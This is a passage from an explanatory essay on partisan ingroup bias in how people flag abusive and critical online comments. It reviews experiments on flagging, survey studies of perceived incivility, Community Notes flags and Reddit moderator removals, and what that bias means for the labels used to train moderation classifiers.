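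The threshold and the sensitivity both differ by about 0.35 between the two rows, so the calculation doesn't show a change in threshold alone. But the difference in sensitivity is less certain. If participants had flagged 1% of the criticism of the other party instead of 0.5%, the sensitivity for that party would have been 2.17, close to the 2.07 for their own. The threshold would still have been higher for the other party, at 1.24. This would be true even if participants had flagged 2% of the criticism of both parties, because they flagged less of the abuse of the other party. The most secure conclusion is that people mainly lower their threshold when their own side is attacked. The threshold was also lower for participants' own side in each of the other four experiments.

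Part of the apparent loss of sensitivity may also come from assuming that the two bell curves are equally wide. The abusive comments ranged from calling people a disgrace to calling for their murder, so they probably varied more in how bad they seemed than the critical ones did. If they varied about three times as much, a lower threshold could explain the party results without any change in sensitivity.

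These figures are averages over many people, and in the party experiment different people judged each target. The averages combine people who judge carefully with people who flag everything or nothing, who show no ability to tell the two kinds of comment apart. We also can't tell from the calculation whether readers have a lower threshold for flagging comments about their own side or whether every such comment seems worse to them, because either would produce the same flags.

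### When criticism outnumbers abuse

Participants read equal numbers of abusive and critical comments, but in most real discussions criticism is probably much more common. This makes the small bias on criticism more important.

Suppose a news article has 420 comments attacking one party, 20 of them abusive and 400 merely critical. A supporter of that party and a supporter of the other read them all, and each flags at the average rates from the party experiment.

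| Reader | Abusive comments flagged | Critical comments flagged | All flags | Share of flags on abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of the party under attack | 10.1 | 8 | 18.1 | 56% |
| Supporter of the other party | 8.8 | 2 | 10.8 | 81% |

The supporter of the party under attack flags about seven more comments than the other reader. About one of these is abusive, and the other six are criticism. The bias per comment is larger for abuse, but critical comments are 20 times as common.

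Criticism accounts for most of the extra flags when the ratio of critical to abusive comments is higher than the ratio of the abuse gap to the criticism gap. In the party experiment, the gap was 6.7 points for abuse and 1.5 points for criticism, so the threshold is about 4.5 critical comments for each abusive one. In the other experiments, it is between about two and three.

The example is more extreme for Republicans alone. A Republican reader would flag about 11 abusive and 15 critical comments if they were about Republicans, but about eight abusive comments and one critical one if they were about Democrats. These are averages, and most Republicans might flag no criticism while a few flag dozens of comments.

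A rule that requires several flags per comment, like the one the Disqus researchers used, could remove the bias on abuse but greatly magnify the bias on criticism. If 100 readers, all from the same party, saw each comment and flagged at the rates in the party experiment, an abusive comment would almost certainly collect three flags whichever party it attacked. A critical comment would have about a 32% chance of collecting three if it were about the readers' own party, but only about a 1% chance if it were about the other.

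This calculation assumes that readers decide independently and that all critical comments are equally provocative. In practice, flags would probably concentrate on the harshest criticism, such as the comment that a party's voters are "not very intelligent". People also flag far less on real sites than they did in the experiments, so fewer comments of either kind would collect three flags. Still, most flagged videos on YouTube stayed up, which suggests that flags on permitted content are common outside the laboratory too.

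If moderators review every flag carefully, the bias in flagging abuse is the more serious problem, because moderators never see what nobody flags, while the extra flags on criticism mostly waste their time. If engineers use raw flags as labels, the bias in flagging criticism is likely to be more serious, because a classifier would learn from hundreds of ordinary remarks marked as abuse.

### Why it matters who seems to be speaking

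Psychologists have studied reactions to criticism of groups for more than 20 years, mostly by varying who makes it. *Rules of engagement* (Adelman and Verkuyten, 2020) describes earlier research which found that people accept praise of their group equally well from anyone, but are more defensive about criticism from outsiders than from fellow members. This is known as the intergroup sensitivity effect.

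The effect is relevant to flagging even though Enock and colleagues varied the target and not the speaker. Their comments had no usernames, so participants had to guess who wrote them. A Democrat who reads that Democrats don't understand economics will probably assume a Republican wrote it, but may assume a fellow Democrat wrote the same comment about Republicans. Some of the bias on criticism could therefore be a reaction to the presumed speaker.

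A large recent experiment suggests that the effect is real but modest. In *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures*, Thürmer, McCrea and Beck (2025) showed 2,207 people in Canada, China and Japan four comments criticising their own country or another one, and attributed each comment either to someone from the criticised country or to a foreigner. Participants then decided how many prize-draw tickets the commenter deserved, and gave up half a ticket of their own for each one they withheld.

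In all three countries, people rated criticism of their own country about 0.3 standard deviations less constructive when it seemed to come from a foreigner, and they awarded the commenter fewer tickets, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Canadian and Japanese participants also objected more when a foreigner criticised a country that neither the participant nor the commenter belonged to. Loyalty to one's own group can't explain that reaction, so people may also think it's bad manners to criticise a group one doesn't belong to.

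However, what these researchers call criticism is much harsher than the remarks Enock and colleagues used. The comments, which Thürmer and McCrea (2025) reproduce in *Data from Message Source Effects on Rejection and Costly Punishment of Criticism*, describe the people of a country as "dim-witted" and as having "no honour whatsoever". Much of this would count as abuse under the definitions used for the flagging experiments. The results are therefore weak evidence about how people react to a complaint that a party focuses on the wrong issues.

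Reiman and Killoran (2022) come closer to comparing abuse with criticism in *When group members dissent*. They asked Americans to read about a man called Robert C., who belonged either to the reader's party or to the other one. He criticised a party in one experiment (637 people) and insulted it in another (647 people). Readers reacted more negatively to both criticism and insults aimed at their own party when he belonged to the other party.

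The target of the attack also affected reactions in their results. People reacted more negatively to a fellow member who attacked their shared party than to an opponent who attacked the opponent's own party. They reacted even more negatively to an opponent who attacked the reader's party, so the target mattered even when the speaker was an opponent in both cases. This effect is in the same direction as the bias in flagging, and it appeared for both criticism and insults.

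In *Tolerance of political intolerance*, Walter and Kutlaca (2023) showed invented tweets to Democrats and Republicans. In each tweet, a politician from the participant's own party insulted someone, in one case calling them "a lunatic who should not be trusted". Participants condoned the insults more when the target was a political opponent than when the target was a member of their own party. This also fits the flagging results, although participants may have disapproved of an attack on a fellow party member partly because it was disloyal.

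*Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2021) reports an experiment with the opposite result. The experiment varied both the speaker and the target, and people were more sensitive to criticism of an outgroup than to criticism of their own group. The researchers preregistered it and designed it to detect small effects, so the result is hard to dismiss as a fluke.

The difference most likely comes from the choice of outgroup. Their outgroup had no dispute with the participants, whereas the flagging experiments used opponents in a political argument. People may object when someone insults strangers who have done nothing to them, yet tolerate the same insult aimed at a rival. If so, the bias in flagging should be strongest where two sides are in conflict, and it could disappear or reverse for comments about groups that readers have no quarrel with.

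## Why do people flag this way?

The gap in flagging has three plausible explanations. People may perceive an attack on their own side as worse than the same attack on the other side. They may perceive the two attacks as equally bad but have a lower threshold for flagging when their own side is the target. Or they may use flags strategically, to help their side or silence the other. Biased perception has the most direct evidence, but the flagging experiments can't distinguish it from a lower threshold.

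People may flag less abuse of their opponents because they are reluctant to act on it or because they see it as milder. Only the second would affect training labels from paid raters, who have to judge every comment they receive.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a comment has a severity of *s*, and readers add an amount *b* to it when the comment attacks their own side. They flag the comment if the total exceeds their threshold, *t*. The condition *s* + *b* > *t* is the same as *s* > *t* − *b*, so raising *b* by one point produces the same flags as lowering *t* by one point. This is why researchers could not use the signal detection calculation to distinguish the two explanations. To do that, they also need a measure of how bad the comments seem to people.

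Enock and colleagues did not collect severity ratings, and their instruction to flag whatever people found offensive and would normally flag combines perception with willingness to act. With ratings as well as flags, the explanations would make different predictions:

| Explanation | Severity ratings of the same comment | Flags on comments rated equally severe | Gap if a flag removes the comment |
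|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Higher when it attacks one's own side | Equal for both sides | About the same |
| Threshold | Equal for both sides | More for one's own side | About the same |
| Strategy | Equal for both sides | More for one's own side | Larger |

Strategy also predicts many flags on criticism, since a polite argument can damage a party as much as an insult.

### Do attacks on one's own side seem worse?

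In *Partisan Bias of Perceived Incivility and its Political Consequences*, Liang and Zhang (2021) ran two survey experiments in Hong Kong that measured how people perceive comments, without asking them to flag any. The first had 1,207 participants, of whom 587 identified with the localist, pro-democracy or pro-establishment camp. These partisans read a news story and two comments that attacked either their own camp or an opposing one. Some saw only civil disagreement, such as a remark that the camp had no evidence for its claim. The others saw one comment that accused the camp of lying and one that swore at it. Participants rated how uncivil, impolite, unnecessary and disrespectful each comment was on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the answers.

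The averages below come from the researchers' regression.

| Comments | About the other camp | About one's own camp | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil disagreement | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Swearing and accusations of lying | 3.9 | 5.3 | 1.4 |

Overall, participants rated an attack on their own camp 1.32 points worse than an attack on the other camp, while uncivil wording added only 1.11 points. They found civil disagreement with their own camp about as uncivil as swearing and accusations of lying aimed at their opponents. In the second experiment, with 611 partisans, the gap between attacks on the two camps was 1.70 points. These participants rated an accusation that their own camp was lying as worse (5.1) than an obscenity aimed at the other camp (4.4).

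The first experiment also included 620 people who identified with neither side, and their ratings fell between those of the two sides. Compared with them, partisans exaggerated attacks on their own side and played down attacks on the other. Enock and colleagues had no neutral participants, so we don't know whether both tendencies affect flagging.

In Hong Kong, the target of a comment mattered slightly more than its wording, whereas in the flagging experiments the wording mattered far more. These results are compatible because a critical remark can seem much ruder when it is about one's own party and still be far too mild for people to report.

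However, the ratings may not measure only perception. People can call a comment "unnecessary" simply because they disagree with it, and partisans can show loyalty, without losing anything, by rating an attack on their camp harshly. The gap was about 2.0 points among people who found the comments fairly easy to rate and 0.6 among those who found them harder. It disappeared among the 52 people who had the most difficulty. Liang and Zhang take this as a sign that people become defensive when a threat to their group is clear. But strong partisans may also find rating easy because they already know which side they support.

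Anger doesn't seem to explain the ratings. Participants reported similar levels of sadness, anger and anxiety whichever camp the comments attacked, although they reported these emotions only after rating the comments.

*'They Saw a Protest'* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011), an American experiment, suggests that loyalties can also affect what people think they have seen. All participants watched the same video of a demonstration. The researchers told half of them that it was a protest against abortion outside a clinic, and the other half that it was a protest outside a military recruitment office against the ban on openly gay people serving. Participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit by the demonstrators against the police who had dispersed them, according to the blog of the Cultural Cognition Project, the research group behind the study.

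People with opposing cultural outlooks disagreed sharply about whether the demonstrators had obstructed and threatened pedestrians, and so did people who shared an outlook but had been told the protest was about different things. Enock and colleagues describe this as a difference between Republicans and Democrats, but Kahan and colleagues grouped people by cultural outlook, which is related to party but not the same.

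Readers can disagree about what a comment means, even though its words aren't open to dispute the way events in a crowded video are. One comment in the party experiment proposes burning the party and asks who else is in. A reader might take that as a threat to their own party but as a tasteless joke about the other. The protest study has the same weakness as the ratings, though. The jurors' answers affected who should win the case, so anyone who wanted the demonstrators to lose had a reason to report threats.

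### Do people need less provocation to act?

*When do we care about political neutrality?* (Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2018) comes closer to separating perception from action, although it is about biased news, not abuse. In the first study, 346 Israelis read an article about the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and said how biased it was and in which direction. They then said whether, as the editor, they would approve it or demand a correction.

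Among left-wing and right-wing voters who perceived the same level of bias, 43% demanded a correction when the bias harmed their side, compared with 16% when it helped. This is what we would expect if people have a lower threshold for acting on bias that harms their side. But only about 34 people perceived a bias in favour of their own side, so the 16% is imprecise.

People had also, in effect, chosen which kind of bias they saw. To avoid this, the researchers ran another study in which they randomly assigned 344 Israelis to read an article that favoured Netanyahu or one that was hostile to him. Among right-wing voters, 55% demanded a correction to the hostile article and 13% to the favourable one. Left-wing voters leaned slightly the other way, with 25% demanding a correction to the hostile article and 31% to the favourable one.

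A third study makes the distinction between perception and threshold less clear. Its 196 American participants were asked about allegations that Facebook's staff had suppressed conservative news. Among those who agreed that this would be bias against conservatives if true, the conservatives considered it more serious than the liberals did (5.2 compared with 3.8 on a seven-point scale) and were more likely to want Facebook to change how it selected news (92% compared with 76%). The same could happen with flagging, if readers agree that a comment is abusive but consider it worse when it targets their own side.

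People can be quicker to flag abuse of their own side without wishing to harm the other. In Ofcom's 2021 survey, about a quarter of those who took no action over harmful content said it did not affect them directly. A Democrat could think an attack on Republicans is just as vile as one on Democrats and still leave it for a Republican to report.

### Are people trying to help their side?

In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) tested for strategic behaviour with false news headlines. In summer 2021, they showed 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans two headlines each, one that suited the participant's own party and one that suited the opposing party. They told participants that fact-checkers had established that both were false.

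The researchers distinguish three reasons why partisans might disagree about removing such headlines:

- **Fact gap:** they disagree about which headlines are false.
- **Party promotion:** they want to keep falsehoods that help their party and remove those that hurt it, whatever they believe about their accuracy.
- **Preference gap:** one party wants more falsehoods removed than the other does, regardless of who benefits.

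The preference gap was by far the largest.

| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| Would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

Party promotion was smaller, and only Democrats showed it. They wanted to remove 75% of the headlines that suited Republicans and 64% of those that suited their own party. They were also 13 percentage points more likely to report a headline as harmful if it suited Republicans. Republicans treated both kinds of headline alike.

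Strategy doesn't explain all of even this difference. Participants rated a fifth of the headlines as accurate despite the fact-checkers' verdict, and did so more often when a headline suited their party. Appel and colleagues estimate that perceived accuracy accounted for 62% of the Democrats' bias in wanting headlines removed, but only 32% of their bias in reporting them. Beliefs about accuracy therefore leave about 7 points of the reporting bias unexplained. The estimate assumes that no unmeasured trait affects both what people believe and what they report.

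Those 7 points do not necessarily reflect strategy either. Most of the headlines denigrated politicians, and Democrats may have thought a lie about their own politicians was more harmful than an equally false one about Republicans.

A preference gap can't by itself produce ingroup bias, because it raises or lowers a person's flags on both targets. It can still give a dataset more flags from one party. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* reports that partisan differences over removing misinformation remained even among people with accurate beliefs. Abuse seems less divisive. Democrats and Republicans flagged similar amounts overall in the party experiment, although flagging there didn't remove anything.

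The power to delete comments gives people a more direct way to silence opponents. In *Censoring political opposition online*, Ashokkumar, Talaifar and colleagues (2020) studied supporters of causes such as abortion rights and gun rights on what appeared to be online forums. Participants were more likely to delete comments that opposed their cause than comments that supported it, even when the opposing comments were courteous. The tendency was stronger among people whose cause was central to their identity. Offensive language can't explain the deletion of courteous comments, so some people evidently use moderation tools against views they dislike.

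*Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* lists several reasons why people might block political opponents, including dislike, fear of harassment and a wish to see less of their content. The same motives could lead someone to flag an opponent's comment without planning to help their own side or thinking about its effect on other readers.

### How the explanations fit the flagging experiments

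Participants in the flagging experiments flagged about half of the abuse aimed at their opponents and left at least 95% of the criticism of their own side unflagged, although flagging took only a click. If they had simply used flags to help their side, they would have flagged nearly every attack on it and almost none on their opponents.

The averages don't rule out a strategic minority. Suppose a few people never flag abuse of the other side but otherwise behave like everyone else. In the party experiment, 13% of participants behaving this way would produce the whole gap by reducing the flag rate from 50.5% to 43.8%. In the other experiments, it would take between 6% and 18%.

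These people could not have been trying very hard to silence opponents. If the same 13% had flagged all criticism of their own party, the flag rate for that criticism would have been at least 13%, but it was 2%. They would have to refuse to help the other side without censoring criticism of their own party.

The raw data are public, so other researchers could look for such a minority. If a minority explains the party result, the share of participants who flagged no abuse should be about 13 points higher among those who saw attacks on the other party. A small shift in most people's perception or threshold would probably produce a smaller difference.

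The gap for each comment would also help distinguish between these explanations. A small shift in perception or in the threshold for flagging would change decisions only on borderline comments. Most people should then flag a call to hang a party's supporters whichever party it names, and the gap should be widest for insults that readers disagree about. People who refuse to flag any attack on their opponents would not flag even a call to hang those opponents. Enock and colleagues report averages over all 24 abusive comments, which can't show how the gap varies between comments.

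### Why the gap was smaller in the mixed feed

Enock and colleagues suggest that the mixed feed in the second abortion experiment reduced the gap by reminding people that both sides suffer abuse. They did not measure whether participants had this thought, and there are other possible explanations, including a wish to appear fair.

The mixed feed may have made inconsistency easier to notice. Someone who has just flagged a comment comparing one group of women to animals may feel obliged to flag a similar insult aimed at the other group, without feeling any more sympathy for its members.

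Participants also saw only 12 abusive comments about their own side, instead of 24. If people become more protective with each attack, halving the number would lead them to flag a smaller share. This could explain why they flagged less of the abuse aimed at their own side, but not why they flagged slightly more of the abuse aimed at the other side. That increase was only 2.9 points and could be due to chance. The whole change in the gap was nearly 8 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points, judging by the spread of results in these experiments, so chance is less likely to explain it.

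The order of the comments could help test these ideas. Until a participant has seen both sides attacked, a mixed feed is no different from a feed with one target. If exposure to both sides reduces the bias, the gap should start large and shrink as people read on. Enock and colleagues did not keep the order of comments in the party experiment. If the order is also missing from the abortion data, this test needs a new experiment.

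Another version could mix attacks on participants' own side with attacks on a group outside the dispute, so that participants see fewer attacks on their own side but no abuse of their opponents. If the flag rate for abuse of their own side still fell, the smaller number of attacks would explain the drop better than a reminder of shared suffering.

The smaller gap in the mixed feed is easiest to explain if people flag by a threshold that they can adjust once they notice a double standard. Strategy explains it less well, because partisans could still protect their own side and ignore attacks on the other. Biased perception could also explain it if comparing the two kinds of attack makes people reconsider how bad each one is.

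### An experiment to separate perception from threshold

The most useful new experiment would collect severity ratings and flags for the same comments. Researchers could reuse the 48 comments from the party experiment and swap the targets as before. They would randomly assign some participants to rate each comment's severity and others to flag, so that rating a comment could not influence whether someone flagged it. They could then compare each comment's average severity rating with its flag rate, both when it attacked the readers' own party and when it attacked the other party.

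If perception explains the bias, people should flag comments with the same severity rating equally often, whichever party the comments attack. If people have a lower threshold for flagging attacks on their own side, they should flag those attacks more often even at the same rating.

The results could also show how much each explanation contributes. Suppose participants rated attacks on their own party 0.4 points more severe, and each extra point of severity raised the flag rate by 10 percentage points. Perception would then account for 4 percentage points of the 6.7-point gap in the party experiment. The remaining 2.7 would come from a lower threshold or from strategy.

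Partisans might still exaggerate their ratings out of loyalty. To discourage this, researchers could pay some participants for correctly predicting how severe non-partisan readers found each comment. Appel and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how such payments affect partisan differences. If the bias persisted among paid participants, it would be hard to dismiss as a show of loyalty. The result would be harder to interpret if the bias disappeared, because people can find an insult severe while knowing that others find it mild.

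To distinguish a lower threshold from strategy, researchers would need to test flags that have consequences. They could tell some flaggers that each flag removes the comment from a feed that other participants will read, and tell the rest that flags go only to the research team. A larger gap in the first group, especially for criticism, would be evidence of strategy.

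## Does the bias hold for both parties, and on real platforms?

Neither party is consistently more biased than the other. A clear bias appeared only among Republicans in some experiments and only among Democrats in others, and the pattern changes with the topic. On real platforms, people also act more often against content from the opposing side, but that evidence concerns misleading posts and moderators' removals. Nobody appears to have tested for the bias using a platform's records of who flagged which abusive comments.

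### Why Democrats may be biased too

In the party experiment by Enock and colleagues, only Republicans showed a clear bias. The p-value for Democrats was 0.901, which means if they had no bias, chance would produce a gap at least as large as theirs about 90% of the time. It doesn't mean Democrats are 90% likely to be unbiased.

The experiment also included too few Democrats, only 161, to settle whether they share the bias. If their true bias were 6.7 points, the average for the whole sample, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about six times in ten, judging by the reported p-values. To detect it four times in five, the researchers would have needed roughly 450 to 500 Democrats.

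Comparing the two parties directly gives better evidence that they differ. If they were equally biased and people saw abuse of either party as equally bad, chance would produce a difference this large only about once in 80 tries. But the comparison can't rule out the other explanation, that members of both parties saw abuse of Republicans as worse.

### No steady difference between left and right

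Another American experiment found slightly more bias on the Democratic side. In *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, Martel, Allen and colleagues showed 2,380 people a page of 80 headlines in late 2022. Sixty of the headlines were political, split evenly between true and false and between those that suited one party and those that suited the other. Participants could flag any headline they thought was false or misleading, but had to explain each flag in writing.

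Participants flagged false headlines far more often than true ones. In the study's regression, the odds of a flag on a false headline were about 26% higher if it suited the other party rather than the participant's own. For true headlines, they were about 24% higher. These figures fall within the range of 17% to 63% that Enock and colleagues found for abuse, although a headline can suit one party without attacking the other. Participants who leaned Republican showed slightly less of this bias, but they also flagged more true headlines by mistake.

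The table compares the two sides in the experiments on flagging, together with Martel and colleagues' study of flags on Twitter.

| Study | What people flagged | Side with more bias |
|---|---|---|
| Enock and colleagues, party politics | Abuse | Republicans |
| Enock and colleagues, vaccination | Abuse | Opponents of vaccination, in one of two analyses |
| Enock and colleagues, climate change | Abuse | No clear difference |
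| Enock and colleagues, abortion, one target | Abuse | No clear difference |
| Enock and colleagues, abortion, both targets | Abuse | Supporters of abortion rights |
| Appel and colleagues | False headlines | Democrats |
| Martel and colleagues, survey | True and false headlines | Democrats, slightly |
| Martel and colleagues, Twitter | Tweets | Republicans, slightly |

The studies differ in topic, date and type of content, and any of these could change which side feels under attack. Some of the differences in their results may also be due to chance. An engineer who corrected a dataset on the assumption that only Republicans flag unfairly could make the labels worse on another topic.

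*Incivility and Political Identity on the Internet* (Rains, Kenski and colleagues, 2017) examined how people react to attacks in a real comment section. It analysed 2,428 comments under 32 political articles in the *Arizona Daily Star*, a Tucson newspaper, in late 2011. Trained coders judged about 21% of the comments uncivil, a category that included name-calling, vulgarity and accusations of lying. They also looked for conservative and liberal commenters, using screen names and profile images such as a party symbol.

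The researchers tested whether people were more likely to post an uncivil comment after someone had attacked liberals or conservatives earlier in the discussion. They did not have data on flags. They concluded that conservatives were less sensitive to attacks on liberals than other commenters were. Their regression coefficients also show how the effect of attacks on a commenter's own side compares with that of attacks on the other side. The figures below are odds ratios, so a value above 1 means that an earlier attack made an uncivil comment more likely.

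| Commenters | After an attack on their own side | After an attack on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Conservatives | 1.7 | 0.5 |

Both groups seem to have reacted more to attacks on their own side, which is consistent with ingroup bias. But the coders could identify only 11 liberals and 26 conservatives, who together wrote about 320 of the comments, and most of the estimates could easily be due to chance. The newspaper's moderators had also replaced the worst comments, just under 2% of the total, with a notice. And a rude reply is a different reaction from a flag, since someone who enjoys an argument may answer an insult without flagging it.

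Readers could also vote comments up or down, which is closer to flagging. Comments by identifiable conservatives received 69% more downvotes than other comments. But Rains and colleagues did not know who cast the votes, so the result could reflect bias among liberal readers or a readership with few conservatives.

### Willingness to flag is not ingroup bias

A party whose members report more content overall is not necessarily more biased. Someone who flags 60% of the abuse aimed at each party has no ingroup bias, while someone who flags 30% of the abuse aimed at their own party and 20% of the abuse aimed at the other is biased, despite flagging much less.

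In July 2021, Feezell, Conroy and colleagues showed four inflammatory posts, mixed with harmless ones, to 2,500 members of a panel recruited at random from the American public, and asked which posts they would report for breaking community standards (*Who Gets Flagged?*, 2023). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to report all four.

Ingroup bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference, given which groups the posts attacked. One post called all police officers racist and proposed burning the system down, while another said the country would be better off if supporters of Antifa, a left-wing protest movement, were dead. If people had reported only attacks on groups they sympathised with, Republicans would probably have reported the police post more often than Democrats did, and the Antifa post less often. Democrats could also have had an ingroup bias, in which case the gap between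 the parties would be wider on the Antifa post.

Feezell and colleagues mainly tested whether people report a post more often because of who wrote it. They varied the name and photograph so that the writer appeared to be a Black or white man or woman, or left the writer unidentified. None of these changes had a detectable effect on reporting, and people were no more lenient towards writers of their own race or gender. The comments in the flagging experiments had no names or faces, so it is reassuring that adding them made little difference here. But the researchers did not vary the writer's party, which affected how people reacted to criticism and insults in other experiments.

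Feezell and colleagues designed the posts to offend people without breaking the usual platform rules, so they would count every report as a mistake. But wishing a group of activists dead would probably count as abuse under the definition that Enock and colleagues use. Democrats may therefore be more willing to report posts because they over-report or because they apply a stricter definition of abuse.

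Partisans also appear to agree on which groups most need protection. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, concluded that American partisans agree on which hate speech to censor without knowing it. PsyPost's *Democrats and Republicans may agree more on hate speech than you think* reports that 54.8% of participants favoured removing posts that attacked Palestinians and 54.6% favoured removing those that attacked white people. Support was higher when the targets were Black people or Jews. Hall told the site that Republicans generally support less censorship than Democrats, but that both parties want to censor hate speech against Black people and Jews more than that against white people.

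This shared ranking makes it more plausible that both parties in the party experiment saw abuse of Republicans as worse. But Solomon and colleagues asked about ethnic and religious groups, and people may not rank political parties the same way.

A difference in willingness can produce a label skew even on a site with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, if both parties are biased. Suppose each party flags abuse of its own side 15% more often than abuse of the other, but Democrats flag twice as much as Republicans overall:

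| Readers | Abuse of Democrats flagged | Abuse of Republicans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 11.5% | 10% |
| Republicans | 5% | 5.75% |
| Equal mix of both | 8.25% | 7.9% |

The two biases don't cancel out, and readers as a whole flag about 5% more of the abuse aimed at Democrats.

### Flags on Twitter

The best evidence from a real platform concerns misleading posts. In January 2021, Twitter (now X) launched Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes. Volunteers can flag a tweet as misleading and write a note explaining why. Other volunteers then rate whether the note is helpful.

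Allen, Martel and Rand studied the programme in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022). Martel and colleagues cite it as evidence that volunteers are more likely to flag posts from the other party and to rate notes from their own side highly. Most of the flags still seemed justified. According to MIT Sloan, professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the flagged tweets, and at least one of them agreed that the tweet was misleading in 86% of cases.

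Martel and colleagues then examined 4,442 flags from the first five months of the programme. They inferred each volunteer's politics from the accounts the person followed. For 461 of the flagged tweets, they paid two fact-checkers to judge whether the tweet was misleading and recruited other people to say which party it favoured. The table shows how the flags on these tweets were divided.

| Fact-checkers' verdict | Tweet favoured the other party | Tweet favoured the volunteer's own party |
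|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 67.1% | 11.8% |
| Accurate | 16.2% | 4.8% |

About 83% of the flags were on tweets that favoured the other party, roughly five times as many as on tweets that favoured the volunteer's own. The imbalance was much larger than in the headline survey, but the two results measure different things. Everybody in the survey saw the same headlines, whereas people on Twitter choose whom to follow and which tweets to examine, and nobody counted the tweets that volunteers saw but did not flag. Volunteers who looked for their opponents' mistakes could produce a five-to-one imbalance even if they judged each tweet fairly. The sample also contains an unusually large share of tweets with three or more notes, and these may be more divisive than the rest.

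In both the survey and the Twitter data, the more partisan half of participants wrote more flags and showed more bias. In the survey, Martel and colleagues measured political motivation by combining hostility to the other party, strong views on issues and political knowledge. The more motivated half wrote about two-thirds of all flags and was also more accurate, with 77% of its flags on false headlines, compared with 61.5% for the other half. On Twitter, the volunteers with more extreme politics wrote 2,549 flags and the more moderate half wrote 1,610, but the two groups were almost equally accurate (78.9% and 79.1%).

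Martel and colleagues argue that platforms should welcome partisans, because few other people are willing to do the work. Nearly a third of the survey participants flagged nothing, as did about three-quarters of the volunteers whom Twitter accepted. This is a good argument for using partisans to find more misleading posts, but their flags can skew the labels in training data even if every flag is correct. If the most active volunteers come from one party, they will find many of the other party's false tweets and leave their own party's unflagged.

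### Removals by Reddit's moderators

On Reddit, volunteer moderators run the site's communities, called subreddits, and can remove comments themselves. Huang, Choi and Wan (2024) analysed removed comments from 1.2 million users, estimating people's politics from their writing and their connections on the site. Moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments whose political orientation differed from their own. The abstract doesn't give the size of the difference, so we can't compare it with the gaps in the flagging experiments.

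Çıtak (2024), in *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits*, reports that the study covered more than 600 million comments. In an interview with Godfrey (2024) for *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, Huang said that the data came from more than a hundred independent communities organised around places. Reddit leans left on average, but Huang said that biased moderation "is not limited to any one side".

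Moderators on each side remove more comments from the other, which helps to rule out the explanation that right-wing users break more rules than left-wing users everywhere. If they did, all moderators, including those on the right, would remove more right-wing comments.

Another possible explanation is that people behave worse among opponents. A conservative who is polite in a conservative community may be sarcastic or abusive in a liberal one, and a liberal may do the reverse. Even fair moderators would then remove more comments from the other side. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare how often moderators remove equally abusive comments from each side.

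Experiments on moderation avoid the problem because researchers can control what the comments say. In *Censoring Political Opposition Online*, participants were more likely to remove opponents' comments even when these were courteous. According to Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet*, the researchers wrote the comments and recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. These participants had no experience running the community and no working relationship with its members, so they may have been quicker to remove comments than real moderators would be. Still, the experiments and the Reddit data together make it likely that some of the political difference in removals is bias.

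Moderators differ from ordinary flaggers, but their decisions can feed more directly into a classifier's training, as they did with Reddit's harassment filter. Any bias in those decisions would carry over into the labels.

### Could one side simply break more rules?

Unequal flags or removals are weak evidence of bias by themselves, because one side may post more content that breaks the rules. *Reasoning About Political Bias in Content Moderation* uses two criteria to distinguish bias from this difference in content. Independence requires moderators to remove the same share of each side's comments, while separation requires this only among comments that deserve removal equally.

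Suppose left-wing and right-wing users each post 1,000 comments, and 50 of the left-wing comments and 100 of the right-wing ones are abusive. Moderators who remove 80% of the abuse from each side will take down 40 left-wing comments and 80 right-wing ones. These removals violate independence but satisfy separation. If the moderators instead removed 50 abusive comments from each side, they would satisfy independence but remove all of the abuse from the left and only half from the right.

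Separation is the better test for bias because it accounts for what people posted, which can change the results. *Bias Misperceived* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2019) examined 84,068 comments on 258 YouTube videos. It found that comments on right-leaning videos were more likely to disappear, but found no evidence that political bias was the reason.

The YouTube result is compatible with the Reddit result. The YouTube study tested whether moderation treats one side worse overall, while ingroup bias depends on whether the person who flags or removes a comment belongs to the side the comment attacks or the side it supports. If people on both sides are equally biased and equally active, neither side is treated worse overall, even though every decision is skewed.

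Even with an unbiased measure of hate speech that everybody accepted, moderators would remove more comments on some topics than on others, because people discuss some topics in more toxic language. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026) make this point in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, which simulates the removal of toxic posts from a sample of 5 million American political tweets. At a commonly used cut-off for toxicity, the remaining content changed about as much as if they had removed 4 of 67 topics at random.

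There is evidence that Republicans post more misleading content than Democrats. beSpacific's *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a study of Community Notes, in which volunteers with diverse views agreed that posts were misleading 2.3 times as often for Republicans as for Democrats. According to the abstract, biased raters cannot account for this. Agreement across political lines makes it hard for one party to push through unfair notes, but the ratio could still be too high if Democrats write more of the notes, because raters can only agree on notes that someone has written.

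A difference of this size could not explain the imbalance that Martel and colleagues found. Suppose that Republicans posted 2.3 misleading tweets for each one from Democrats, and that all volunteers saw the same tweets and flagged them without bias. Democrats would then place about 70% of their flags on tweets that favoured the other party, and Republicans about 30%. If both groups flagged equally often, the overall share would be 50%. Even if Democrats wrote every flag, it would be 70%, below the actual 83%. The main alternative to bias is therefore that volunteers see, or look for, more misleading tweets from their opponents.

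Applying the same correction to abuse requires a fair measure of how abusive each comment is. Researchers usually get one from human raters or from a classifier trained on the raters' labels. If those raters favour their own side, controlling for their judgements could hide a real bias or make one appear where none exists.

### When abuse reaches only one side

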